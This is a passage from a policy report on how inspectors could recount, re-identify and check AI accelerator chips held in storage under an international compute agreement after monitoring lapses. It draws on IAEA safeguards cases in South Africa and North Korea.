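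The same method could work for chips if someone had altered a large number of them. Suppose an alteration makes each chip draw one extra watt during a standard test, and the readings for normal chips have a standard deviation of five watts. The test would miss a single altered chip, or even a single altered server. But the average of 400 chips would have a standard deviation of only a quarter of a watt, so a one-watt increase would stand out clearly. A faulty power meter could cause the same increase, so inspectors would have to check the meter against a known load.

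Inspectors could follow the IAEA's nested sampling plans, which divide a sample among two or three methods and use the most precise one as little as possible. In the example store, they might weigh 1,250 crates, count and start the servers in 258, and send a few chips to a laboratory.

### The same chips at two sites

An accurate count at each site can still give the wrong total. Suppose the state has taken 13 servers from the store, and has a data centre a day's drive away with thousands of the same model. Inspectors plan to visit the store on Monday and the data centre on Thursday. On Sunday the state brings 13 servers from the data centre to the store, and on Tuesday it takes them back. Both counts match the declarations, but inspectors have counted the 104 chips in those servers twice.

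A state could hide missing chips by bringing in chips of the same model from another site for the count. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it with simultaneous inspections, visiting two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. For chips, that period has to be shorter than the time it takes to pack, move and reinstall the servers. The inspections should cover every site from which the state could have borrowed the right model, including data centres, where the chips are in use and inspectors cannot seal them in crates.

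If the monitoring body does not have enough inspectors, it can seal each crate as soon as it has counted the contents. The 13 borrowed servers would then be sealed in the store on Monday, and the data centre would be 13 short on Thursday. This works as long as nobody can defeat the new seals within those three days, so inspectors should not use the seal model whose flaw caused the recount.

The minimum holding period that Baker suggests would make the same trick riskier. If a site must declare every arrival on the same day and keep the chips for at least 14 days, the state cannot lawfully return borrowed servers before inspectors reach the second site. If the data centre's operator said on Thursday that the missing servers had gone to another site, it would have to show that it had already declared their departure, and inspectors could check the declared destination in person. The holding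 period should be longer than the monitoring body needs to count all the sites involved.

At some fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA carries out random inspections at short notice instead of simultaneous ones. The operator declares its operations to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, before it knows when inspectors will come, so it cannot adjust its declarations to suit a visit. Chip stores and data centres could declare their holdings in the same way, so fewer teams would have to travel at once. After a break, though, the state already knows that inspectors are coming, so simultaneous counts are better.

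None of these measures would detect servers borrowed from an undeclared stock, because nobody would be counting that stock. Inspectors can detect borrowed servers only by proving that each chip they count is the original one, and a serial number alone is not enough to prove that.

### How many examinations a whole agreement would need

Random samples could also help inspectors check chips worldwide, even when continuity of knowledge has not been broken. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit declared data centres and look for a random sample of the chips listed in a central registry. In 2023, Baker estimated that inspectors might have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year under such a system.

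He assumed a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, a deliberately high figure, and required a 90 per cent chance of detecting a serious violation. For the lower result, he assumed that a violation would take 100,000 chips working for a year, and for the higher one, 10,000. Unlike the sampling rule above, his formula lets inspectors select the same chip more than once, but the difference is negligible with numbers this large.

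For comparison, Baker notes that the IAEA verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, and he estimates that its inspectors also examined about 140,000 items. His upper figure is about three and a half times that total. He considers the burden acceptable because a world that could afford 2.5 billion AI chips would be much richer than today's. He warns that these are rough calculations, not robust predictions.

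The stock of chips is still far below what Baker assumed. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that millions of AI chips existed, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a more recent estimate of 20.2 million frontier chips. With 20.2 million chips and Baker's other assumptions, about 460 to 4,700 examinations a year would be enough.

But a violation may also take far fewer chips than Baker assumed. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, about 80 chips running for a year could break the agreement. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 80 chips out of 20.2 million, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 a year. This brings the estimate back to Baker's upper figure, because the population and the number of chips needed for a violation are both about 125 times smaller than he assumed.

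Random examination of the world's chips therefore takes little work if an agreement aims to stop only very large training runs, but much more if it also restricts smaller ones. In that case, inspectors would do better to keep as many idle chips as possible under seal, because checking a seal takes only minutes.

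## Re-identifying individual chips and checking them for alteration

A recount can show that a crate holds eight working accelerators of the right model, but not that they are the same eight that inspectors sealed in it. Someone may have swapped the originals for chips from an undeclared stock, or returned the originals with altered firmware or an extra component on the circuit board. Inspectors therefore need to test separately whether the chips are the originals and whether they have been altered.

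### Labels and serial numbers

Manufacturers print serial numbers on labels and usually also store them in the device, where software can read them. Inspectors should check both, because a careless thief who substitutes another chip may change only one. These checks take seconds and also catch clerical errors.

Labels and stored identification numbers are weak evidence of a chip's identity against someone who has prepared to fake them. In the dummy-server case, a hair dryer was enough to move the labels. A stored number is harder to change, but the chip's firmware usually reports it, and someone who can replace the firmware may be able to make it report any number.

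Serial numbers are still useful as an index. An inspector can use the number to compare the chip with one enrolled fingerprint instead of searching all 10,000, which makes a false match much less likely.

### Keys built into the chip

A device key is harder to copy. The manufacturer puts a secret number, the private key, into the chip and publishes a matching public key. To test the chip, an inspector sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. The random number is different each time, so a forger can't pass the test by replaying an earlier response.

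Nvidia's recent data-centre accelerators already work this way as part of their confidential computing feature. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis that includes experiments on an H100, describes the process. Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each chip, and a chain of five certificates connects that key to Nvidia's root certificate. When the chip starts, it combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce another key, which signs a report on the chip's condition. Inspectors should record each chip's identity certificate at the baseline, because the identity key, unlike the signing key, does not depend on the firmware.

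*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the same kind of check on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers network cards and the switches that connect accelerators. But Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that many rented accelerators, especially consumer and workstation models, do not offer such a check to ordinary users. Before sealing the crates, inspectors should find out which models in storage respond to a challenge.

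The check also depends on the manufacturer. The draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that rival states are unlikely to trust a commercial vendor to withstand foreign governments, let alone its own government, and therefore rejects any design with a single chain of trust. A monitoring body can reduce this dependence by recording each chip's public key itself, so that it doesn't later need Nvidia to say which key belongs to which chip. It still has to assume that each private key exists only inside its chip.

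That assumption can fail. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access and specialised laboratory equipment might be able to extract the keys. They cite Nvidia's documentation that confidential computing is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks. A thief who extracted a key could build it into a substitute, which would answer every challenge correctly. Each chip has a different key, so the attack would probably suit someone who wanted a few chips better than someone who wanted thousands.

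### Fingerprints left by manufacture

An intrinsic fingerprint comes from small physical differences that even the manufacturer cannot control, so there is no stored secret to extract. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physically unclonable function, or PUF. *Quantum Computer Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) traces the idea to two papers from 2002. One used the speckle pattern made by shining a laser on a token full of tiny scattering particles, and the other used variations in silicon circuits.

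| Fingerprint | What inspectors measure | Power needed | Main difficulty for stored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory start-up pattern | The value each memory cell takes when it receives power | Yes, after a complete shutdown | The chip or its software may clear the pattern first |
| Circuit timing | How long signals take to cross the chip | Yes | Readings vary with the chip's workload |
| Computing behaviour | The order in which parts of the chip finish a race | Yes | The pattern may change after a restart |
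| Package surface | The fine texture of the package or circuit board | No | A heat sink may cover it, and handling can scratch it |
| X-ray image | Hidden solder joints and wiring | No | It identifies the package and board rather than the silicon |

#### Memory start-up patterns

Static memory (SRAM) cells settle at 0 or 1 when powered on, and most cells in a given chip settle the same way each time. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen read these patterns from 17 Nvidia GTX 295 graphics devices in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs* (2015). They compared one device with its own earlier reading, and about 5 per cent of the bits differed. Between devices, 40 to 60 per cent differed, which is close to what random patterns would give.

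The method stopped working when the researchers updated Nvidia's driver software, which then appeared to clear much of the memory before they could read it. On a newer Nvidia card, they could not read the pattern at all. They thought the vendors were deliberately suppressing the effect, since leftover memory contents can leak private data. The parties to an agreement could ask manufacturers to give inspectors protected access, but inspectors cannot assume they have it today.

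Tests on small processors provide good evidence of how temperature affects SRAM PUF readings. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, tested 14 microcontrollers of each of two related models. They took a reference pattern at 25 °C, and about 4 per cent of the bits in later readings at that temperature differed from it. The averages rose to between 5 and 7 per cent at 10 °C and between 5 and 8 per cent at 50 °C, and the worst single reading differed by 11.4 per cent. The error rate depends on how far the temperature at the later check differs from the temperature at enrolment. Inspectors should therefore record the temperature when they enrol a chip, and let a crate from a cold warehouse warm up before they test it.

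Ageing has a smaller effect. For *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), Wang, Selimis and colleagues switched 16 small circuit boards on and off about 11 million times each over two years. The share of differing bits rose from 2.49 to 2.97 per cent. The main cause was gradual change in transistors while they were switched on, so chips that stay off in storage should change less. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) uses the same drift to recognise second-hand chips, so an unexpectedly large change might be a sign of past use.

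Accelerators also carry large amounts of DRAM, a kind of memory that stores each bit as an electric charge. *Towards Implementation of Robust and Low-Cost Security Primitives for Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2018) reports that fingerprints from three DRAM devices were more stable than expected when the researchers used heat to speed up ageing. A monitoring body could reasonably test whether fingerprints from an accelerator's memory are similarly stable.

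#### Timing on data-centre accelerators

Designers can build timing fingerprints into a chip. *Hardware-Rooted PUF Fingerprinting for Device-Level Traceability in Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes circuits that compare the frequencies of several oscillating loops, or race two signals along parallel paths. Inspectors cannot add such circuits to existing chips, but ordinary software can measure similar timing differences in them.

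In *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) timed how long each of the 142 active processing units in the L40, a data-centre accelerator, took to fetch data from a memory cache that all the units share. Two L40s had almost the same average fetch time, 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the units was so different that a classifier told the two chips apart every time.

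Two chips are far too few to show that every L40 is unique. Alpay and Başaran think the pattern comes partly from manufacturing variation and partly from which units are disabled. The full design has 144 units and each L40 uses 142, so there are only 10,296 possible combinations of disabled units. In a store of 10,000 L40s, thousands of pairs would have the same two units disabled, and the method would have to tell the chips in each pair apart by manufacturing variation alone.

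Heat and heavy use barely changed the overall pattern during an hour at full load, and Alpay and Alpay found the same over six hours on an RTX 5090, a consumer model. The finer details changed with the workload. Alpay and Başaran trained a program to recognise individual processing units on an idle L40, and it was right only 8.5 per cent of the time when the chip was busy. Retraining it on a busy chip raised this to 91.4 per cent. Inspectors should therefore run the same workload at enrolment and at every later check.

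Timing can also reveal a chip's model. Alpay and Alpay could distinguish Nvidia's V100, H200 and B200 by how each divides its memory, which would help inspectors catch an older chip with a newer chip's label. They also report perfect separation between two individual chips, but these were different products, so the result doesn't show that the method can tell apart chips of the same model.

#### Races inside the chip

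Tee and Happel's test is the most relevant to the example store because they used the H200, a close relative of the H100. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they succeed. A number called a seed determines which threads race and how long each waits first, so each seed produces a different fingerprint. If the fingerprint were always the same, a cheater could store it and replay it.

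They rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, at about 2.9 seconds a run. They treated eight of the ten runs as the enrolment record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Using the better of two checks raised this to 100 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100 per cent).

This is the strongest published evidence here on a current data-centre accelerator, and it is encouraging. But Tee and Happel say it is not yet established whether the fingerprints survive transport, power-off and temperature changes. This matters especially for storage. *A methodology to identify identical single-board computers based on hardware behavior fingerprinting* (2021) found that some fingerprints based on computing behaviour identified a device only until it restarted. Such a fingerprint could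 not re-identify a chip that had been stored without power.

A monitoring body could answer the question at modest cost by enrolling several hundred accelerators of one model, switching them off, shipping them, storing them for six months and testing them again. It should do this before an agreement depends on the method.

#### Surfaces and X-rays

A camera with a microscope can record the texture of a chip's package or circuit board, and an X-ray machine can record the shapes of hidden solder joints. Neither method requires powering the chip, so both would work in a warehouse with a small electricity supply and would add no entries to a power log that inspectors might later have to explain.

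These methods are weak because they identify the packaging. A board keeps its texture even if someone replaces a component on it, so inspectors would also need images of the accelerator's own package and joints. Repeated heating and cooling can also change solder joints, and removing a heat sink may mark the surface below. As with the electronic methods, the monitoring body should measure error rates on the chip models it intends to store, including chips that have travelled and chips whose heat sinks have been removed and refitted.

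### How close a match must be

No fingerprint repeats perfectly, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept. Suppose a chip gives a response of 128 bits, and inspectors accept it if no more than 32 bits differ from the enrolled response. If the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, an unrelated chip will differ in about 64 places. The chance that it differs in 32 or fewer is the number of 128-bit patterns that close to the enrolled one, divided by the number of all possible patterns:

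*chance of a false match = (C(128,0) + C(128,1) + … + C(128,32)) ÷ 2^128*

Here C(128,*k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits differ. The result is about 6.4 × 10^-9, or one in 156 million. If inspectors compare the unrelated chip with all 10,000 enrolled chips, the chance of at least one false match is about 10,000 times as high: 6.4 × 10^-5, or one in 16,000.

A stricter limit would make false matches rarer but reject more genuine chips. The next table assumes that each bit of a genuine chip has an 11.4 per cent chance of differing from its enrolled value, which is the worst figure that Zeinzinger and colleagues recorded.

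| Differing bits accepted | Chance that an unrelated chip passes | Chance that a genuine chip fails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 4 × 10^-16 | 5.5 per cent |
| Up to 32 | 6.4 × 10^-9 | 5 in a million |
| Up to 40 | 1.3 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^-10 |

A limit of 20 bits would wrongly reject about 550 of the example store's 10,000 chips on a bad day, and the investigations would overwhelm the inspectors. With a limit of 32 bits, the inspectors could test the whole store and would probably reject no genuine chip.

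The calculation is sensitive to the assumption that ones and zeros are equally likely. In the boards that Wang and colleagues tested, 62.7 per cent of the bits were ones, so two unrelated boards differed in 46.8 per cent of their bits instead of 50. That bias raises the chance of a false match fiftyfold, to 3.2 × 10^-7, or about one in 300 when a chip is compared with 10,000 enrolled chips.

Dependence between bits is a bigger problem. If the bits came in pairs whose two values always matched, the response would contain only 64 independent bits. An unrelated chip would then pass with probability 3.9 × 10^-5, and the chance that it matched at least one of 10,000 enrolled chips would be about one in three. A monitoring body therefore has to measure how independent the bits are on many real chips.

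Longer responses solve most of this. With 1,024 independent bits and the same 25 per cent limit, the probability of a false match is below 10^-50, which leaves plenty of room for some bias and dependence among the bits. Responses of this length should not be hard to obtain, since Van Aubel and colleagues read 490,800 bytes from each of their devices.

This formula does not apply directly to the H200 results, because those fingerprints are lists of finishing positions rather than bits. Tee and Happel instead look for the enrolled fingerprint nearest to the new one. That works when the chip is known to be one of the 24, but an unenrolled substitute would also have a nearest match. Inspectors checking stored chips would therefore have to set a maximum distance and reject any chip beyond it. Even if accuracy did not fall in a larger group, there could be 150 mistakes among 10,000 chips at the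 lower end of the confidence interval, so inspectors would need to repeat the test on every chip that failed.

These figures cover only accidental matches. A forger who knows the enrolled response can try to reproduce it exactly, so the monitoring body should keep the responses secret and use each seed only once. Tee and Happel add that nobody must be able to simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses, but they have not yet established that this is the case. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an adversary who had defeated the known ones would still risk being detected by a new one. Inspectors should also disconnect a server from every network before testing it, so that it cannot pass the challenge to the real chip elsewhere.

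### Why enrolment must come before the break

A fingerprint first taken after a break identifies only the chip now in the crate. If someone replaced the chip during the break, the fingerprint will be the substitute's, and every later check will confirm only that the substitute is still there. Better measurements cannot solve this problem, because there is no earlier fingerprint to compare them with.

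Tee and Happel would enrol chips before the manufacturer sells them. For chips already in use, the best remaining opportunity is the baseline, when inspectors have every crate open. If they test 12 servers at a time, as in a recount, all 1,250 take 105 half-hour batches, or a little over five ten-hour days. Eight runs with each of 20 seeds take about eight minutes, leaving time in each batch to read the device keys and firmware too. Twenty seeds would allow ten later checks of two seeds each.

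If nobody enrolled the chips, some other records can partly replace the missing fingerprints:

| Record | What it can still show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's device certificates | That the chip has a genuine key, and perhaps which serial number belongs to it | That the key is still in its original chip |
| Manufacturer's test data | Whether the chip performs like the one the manufacturer tested | A reliable match, if conditions or instruments have changed |
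| Sales and export records | Which chips the holding state should have | Which of them was in a particular crate |
| Inspection records from other sites | Whether the same chip has appeared elsewhere | Anything about chips that nobody has inspected |

The certificates are probably the most useful of these, because the manufacturer created them before the break and nobody in the holding state could have chosen them afterwards. Test data are less certain to help. Aarne and Petrie note that manufacturers test chips extensively after fabrication, but they do so to find defects, so the measurements may be too coarse to identify a chip. The manufacturer may also have taken them before packaging, and it may not have kept them. A monitoring body should ask manufacturers now what they keep and for how long.

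Aarne and Petrie also propose a census of existing chips, based on manufacturers' records and any government registries. They expect it to reach very high coverage quite easily, because a small number of companies own most of the chips. After a break in continuity of knowledge, inspectors could use the census to check whether an unfamiliar chip was ever sold to another country. But a state that owned two similar chips could still exchange one for the other without contradicting any sales record.

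A holding state may object to enrolment itself. Alpay and Alpay designed their test for customers with no special access, so a fingerprint database might let anyone who can run a program on a chip recognise it later, perhaps in a military data centre. This is a fair concern and another reason to protect the database. The two sides could divide the decryption key so that nobody could search the database unless both agreed.

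### When the key and the fingerprint disagree

Testing both the key and the fingerprint protects against the failure of either, but inspectors will sometimes have to explain conflicting results.

| Device key | Fingerprint | Likely explanations | What inspectors should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | It is the original chip | Test it for alteration |
| Correct | Wrong | The fingerprint has drifted, or someone has moved the key to another chip | Repeat the test under the enrolment conditions, then send the chip to a laboratory |
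| Wrong or missing | Correct | A fault or changed firmware is blocking the key, or someone has forged the fingerprint | Examine the firmware and try another fingerprinting program |
| Wrong | Wrong | It is a different chip | Search the records of the whole store, then those of other sites |

A different chip may be the result of a mistake rather than theft. For example, staff may have put two servers back in the wrong crates after an inspection, in which case a search of the whole store will find both. If the chip matches no record, it came from outside, and inspectors need to find out what happened to the original.

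### A genuine chip that someone has altered

A chip can pass both identity tests and still be unsafe to trust. Someone could change its firmware without changing the silicon, so the fingerprint may stay the same, and the identity key remains in place. Someone could also add a small component to the circuit board without touching the chip.

#### Firmware attestation

Attestation is a signed report on the software and firmware that a device has loaded. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an Nvidia report contains 64 measurements, each of which is a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the measured component changes. The checker compares these with reference values from Nvidia, which are available from a public service described in *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, a wiki page of the internet standards body IETF. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the full check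 confirms, among other things, that the report includes the random number issued for that check and that the measurements match. It also shows whether the chip accepts only approved firmware at start-up and whether its debugging functions are off.

Inspectors also check whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of the certificates. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives the current status of a device's certificate. Inspectors can query this service from their own office, so the storage site does not need an internet connection.

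Storage makes the results easier to interpret. In a working data centre, a changed measurement may mean only that an engineer installed an update. A chip without power cannot update itself, so if the new report shows different firmware from the baseline report, someone has almost certainly had access to the server. Inspectors should copy the altered firmware for investigators before restoring the original.

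Attestation relies on the chip to measure itself, so someone who altered the hardware that takes the measurements might be able to make it report the right values. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* says Nvidia's system is also hard for outsiders to verify because it is proprietary and complex and lacks public specifications. In addition, an attestation report covers only the device that produces it. A server contains network cards, switches, ordinary processors and management chips, and an attacker needs to alter only one of them. Inspectors should collect a report from every component that can produce one and examine the rest by other means.

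#### Imaging

Photographs and X-rays can reveal an added component, a replaced memory chip or solder that someone has reworked. Inspectors can best spot these changes by comparing the images with baseline images of the same board. If there are none, they can use a server of the same version from a crate that the break did not affect, though they will find some innocent differences between production batches.

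Imaging does not damage the server, so inspectors can use it on every crate that someone could have reached. But an ordinary X-ray is too coarse to show a change to a few of the billions of transistors inside a chip. The manufacturer may also worry that detailed images will expose its designs, so inspectors could leave the images at the site in a cabinet sealed by both sides and take away only a list of discrepancies.

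#### Destructive examination

To look for changes in the silicon, a laboratory has to remove the package, strip the chip layer by layer and photograph each layer through a powerful microscope. It then compares the images with the manufacturer's design or with a trusted chip. This is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a small sample this way.

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on about one in 1,000 newly made devices, with the most thorough imaging perhaps used on only some of those. They calculate that if 1,000 devices were compromised, this would have a 63 per cent chance of selecting at least one of them. Sampling at the same rate would select ten of the 10,000 chips in the example store. If someone had altered 1,000 of the chips, the sample would include an altered one about 65 per cent of the time. A sample of thirty would raise this to about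 95 per cent. Destroying thirty chips would cost about $940,000 at 2025 prices, or 0.3 per cent of the store's value.

The same sample would almost certainly miss a small attack. If someone altered only the eight chips in one server, a sample of ten would include any of them less than 1 per cent of the time. Inspectors should therefore supplement the random sample with chips from crates that show signs of opening, chips that draw unusual power and chips whose key and fingerprint do not match.

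#### How much these tests can establish

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against physical tampering by state-level attackers among the problems that still need research.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats foreign processors as untrusted even after inspection. It addresses the broad question of whether a processor is trustworthy, including whether its manufacturer built in a hidden weakness. Inspectors checking stored chips after a break in continuity of knowledge have an easier task, because they only need to know whether anyone has changed a chip since the baseline and can compare it with earlier measurements. They can therefore reach useful conclusions about many kinds of alteration, although they could still miss a very careful change to the silicon.

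Future hardware could make the task easier. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes an enclosure around each accelerator that would detect tampering, erase the chip's secrets and permanently disable it by blowing many microscopic fuses. If the enclosure worked, a chip that still ran and had its key would be good evidence that nobody had opened the enclosure. Inspectors would also have to deal with chips that had disabled themselves by mistake. Current accelerators lack such an enclosure, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues were uncertain how secure they could make it.

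For now, some chips will remain doubtful after every affordable test. Destroying them all would be wasteful if only their integrity is in question. The monitoring body could instead send them to a facility that measures computation with independent equipment, such as monitors on the network cables, and doesn't rely on the chips' own reports. The monitoring body should keep them away from valuable models, since an altered chip could still leak one.

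## What a new baseline cannot restore

Once inspectors have recounted and re-identified the chips, they can seal the crates again and start a new record. This new baseline gives the monitoring body a sound starting point for later checks, but much less information about the gap itself.

### The four claims after a successful recount

Suppose a break left the whole example store unwatched for 45 days, and the recount and tests afterwards went as well as they could.

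A new baseline largely restores the claim about how many chips are in the store. If inspectors opened all 1,250 crates and found 10,000 accelerators, the store held the right number on the day of the count. But the count doesn't show that all the chips were there on day 20 of the gap.

Inspectors can also largely re-establish the chips' identities, provided that they enrolled every chip before the break. If a chip's device key and fingerprint both match, it is very probably the original. Some doubt remains because nobody has yet shown that the most promising fingerprints survive months without power.

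Integrity returns with more doubt, because a careful change to the silicon could escape every test except destructive examination.

A new baseline cannot restore the claim that nobody used the chips during the gap, because none of these tests shows what a chip was doing on day 20. Inspectors can say only that nobody has used the chips since the new baseline. The IAEA faced the same limit over Iran's centrifuge workshops.

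### What a state could keep

The most valuable thing a state could keep is a trained model. According to Scher and colleagues, current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, 500 billion weights take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors have no way to count copies of such a file as they can count chips.

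A state would not need the store to run the model, either. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them, enough for a model of that size, and the agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let anyone keep 16 outside monitored facilities. Control over the large clusters would limit how widely the state could use the model but would not prevent all use.

Even a failed training run can be useful, because engineers learn which methods work and may need less computation next time.

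Someone with access to the crates may also have learned secrets that weaken later checks. The monitoring body can replace its own signing keys, switch to a different model of seal and enrol the chips again with new seeds, but it cannot replace an identity key that the manufacturer fused into a chip. If it suspects that someone extracted those keys, it has to rely on fingerprints from then on. If the holding state took a few chips apart to study their design, it will still have that knowledge after the new baseline is set.

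### An upper limit on the hidden computation

Inspectors who cannot show that the chips were idle can still calculate the most that the chips could have done:

*upper limit = number of exposed chips × peak speed × utilisation × time exposed*

At the speed assumed earlier, the chips in the example store could perform 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.9 million seconds, or about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, in 45 days. That is 16 times the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, and about four times their estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Without further evidence, the monitoring body could not rule out that the state had trained a forbidden model.

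The result depends on the assumed utilisation and arithmetic. With 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation, the limit rises to about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues say that estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given workload still needs research. The parties should therefore agree on the figures before any break, when neither side knows which of them a higher number will hurt.

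The limit also covers only the stored chips. A state that combined them with undeclared chips, or used them to continue an earlier training run, could have trained a model with more total computation than the limit.

Other evidence can bring the limit down. The table shows the effect of several kinds of evidence, each taken alone.

| What inspectors can establish | What remains possible | Most computation, in FLOP |
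|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the 45 days | All the chips ran throughout | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| The chips could only have run elsewhere, in a hall 4 days away each way | All the chips ran for 37 days | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| The same, but moving and installing took 14 days each way | All the chips ran for 17 days | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| Recovered footage covers three rooms throughout and a fourth for 25 days | 2,000 chips ran for 45 days and 2,000 for 20 | 4.5 × 10^24 |
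| Reliable seals are intact on all but 80 crates | 640 chips ran for 45 days | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| No chips left the building, which has a 100-kilowatt supply | About 100 chips ran for 45 days | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| No chips left, and the meter shows 2,000 unexplained kilowatt-hours | Chips ran for about 2,000 chip-hours | 2.9 × 10^21 |

Power evidence lowers the limit the most, but only if other evidence shows that the chips stayed in the building and nobody brought in a generator. The last row also assumes one kilowatt for each chip, including cooling. An operator could get more computation from each kilowatt-hour by running the chips slowly. Even if this tripled the result, the total would stay below 10^22 FLOP, the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for a training run.

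Records that cover only part of a gap can sometimes rule out use of the chips elsewhere during the whole gap. Suppose the loading bay cameras worked for the first 20 days and their footage shows that nothing left. The state then had only the remaining 25 days to move the chips, use them and bring them back. If moving and installing them took 14 days each way, it had no time to use them elsewhere.

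The state may admit that it ran some of the chips and say that the work was permitted. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to test this claim, called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors re-run part of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Baker and colleagues would check the total chip-hours against sensors such as power meters. After a break, compute accounting works only if a meter kept recording, because otherwise nobody knows how many chip-hours the state has to explain.

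Wear and usage counters can support these estimates but should not replace them. Storage drives in a server usually record their hours of operation. If a drive shows 1,000 more hours than at the baseline, someone almost certainly ran the server. An unchanged reading is much weaker evidence that the server sat idle, because a state could have swapped the drive or reset the counter. Similarly, dust in a fan or drift in a chip's memory can indicate use, but its absence is weak evidence of idleness, and neither gives a reliable estimate of the FLOP performed.

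### When nobody verified the first inventory

All these calculations start from a verified baseline. If the holding state had declared 10,000 chips but nobody had verified them, inspectors who later found 10,000 would have confirmed only the present number. The state might have owned 12,000 and moved 2,000 before anyone arrived. Inspectors also could not show that these were the chips the state had declared, because nobody would have enrolled them.

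The period in doubt would also be much longer, because it would start when the state acquired the chips. If that was two years before the first inspection, the upper limit would be about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, 16 times as high as for the 45-day break.

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. Reuters' *Any Trump deal with Iran must tackle nuclear watchdog's blind spots* describes how inspectors at Fordow watched trucks deliver advanced centrifuges in 2024 without knowing where the machines had come from. The problem was larger in South Africa and North Korea in the early 1990s, when each declared an inventory it had built up largely out of inspectors' sight.

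#### South Africa

South Africa signed its safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared its nuclear material the following month. The IAEA could measure what South Africa presented, but it also had to judge whether the country had made more highly enriched uranium than it declared.

An enrichment plant separates uranium-235 without creating or destroying it, so the amount that enters should equal the amount in the product and the waste, after allowing for losses. The IAEA's team calculated this balance for the pilot plant that had made the highly enriched uranium, and the figures did not match. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), poor measurement of the waste may have been the reason. The plant's managers saw little financial value in depleted uranium, so they had no formal programme for checking those measurements.

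The team also compared the plant's records of production, transfers, equipment availability and electricity use. The records were consistent with each other and with the declared production. The team visited every location it asked to see, and reported finding no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

Over the following year, team members made four more visits, examined many thousands of records and substantially reduced the mismatch. They also calculated how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced and compared this with the declaration, much as inspectors could calculate an upper limit on computation. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), it was "reasonable to conclude" that the declaration was consistent with their calculation.

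The result depended partly on luck. Safeguards agreements required states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. A speaker in a recollection published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, says only those records made it possible to assess whether the declaration was complete.

The first report also shows how much a correct inventory can leave out. When the IAEA published it in September 1992, South Africa had not yet disclosed that it had built six nuclear bombs. It had dismantled them, melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian authority before the safeguards agreement took effect. The team had visited the site in the Kalahari where South Africa dug two test shafts in the 1970s, and had found no evidence of nuclear testing there. This was accurate, because South Africa had never tested a bomb at the site, but the report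 did not reveal the weapons programme, which the country's president announced the following March.

South Africa's uranium is a close parallel to borrowed chips because it went into weapons and was later returned. But South Africa had to give up its bombs to return the uranium, whereas a state could return every chip and keep the model it had trained on them.

#### North Korea

North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the residues inside the equipment.

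One form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so the amount of americium in a residue shows roughly when someone purified the plutonium. Albright explains in *North Korean Plutonium Production* (1994) that the residues pointed to separate purification campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from that in the declared product, which suggested that North Korea had processed more fuel than it had declared.

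North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's explanations might account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the residues measured in the equipment.

The samples contradicted North Korea's plutonium declaration but did not establish the true total. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the undeclared plutonium could amount to grams or kilograms. To narrow this down, the agency asked for operating records and access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused access, partly on the grounds that the sites were military and that the request relied on another country's intelligence. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board found that the agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material.

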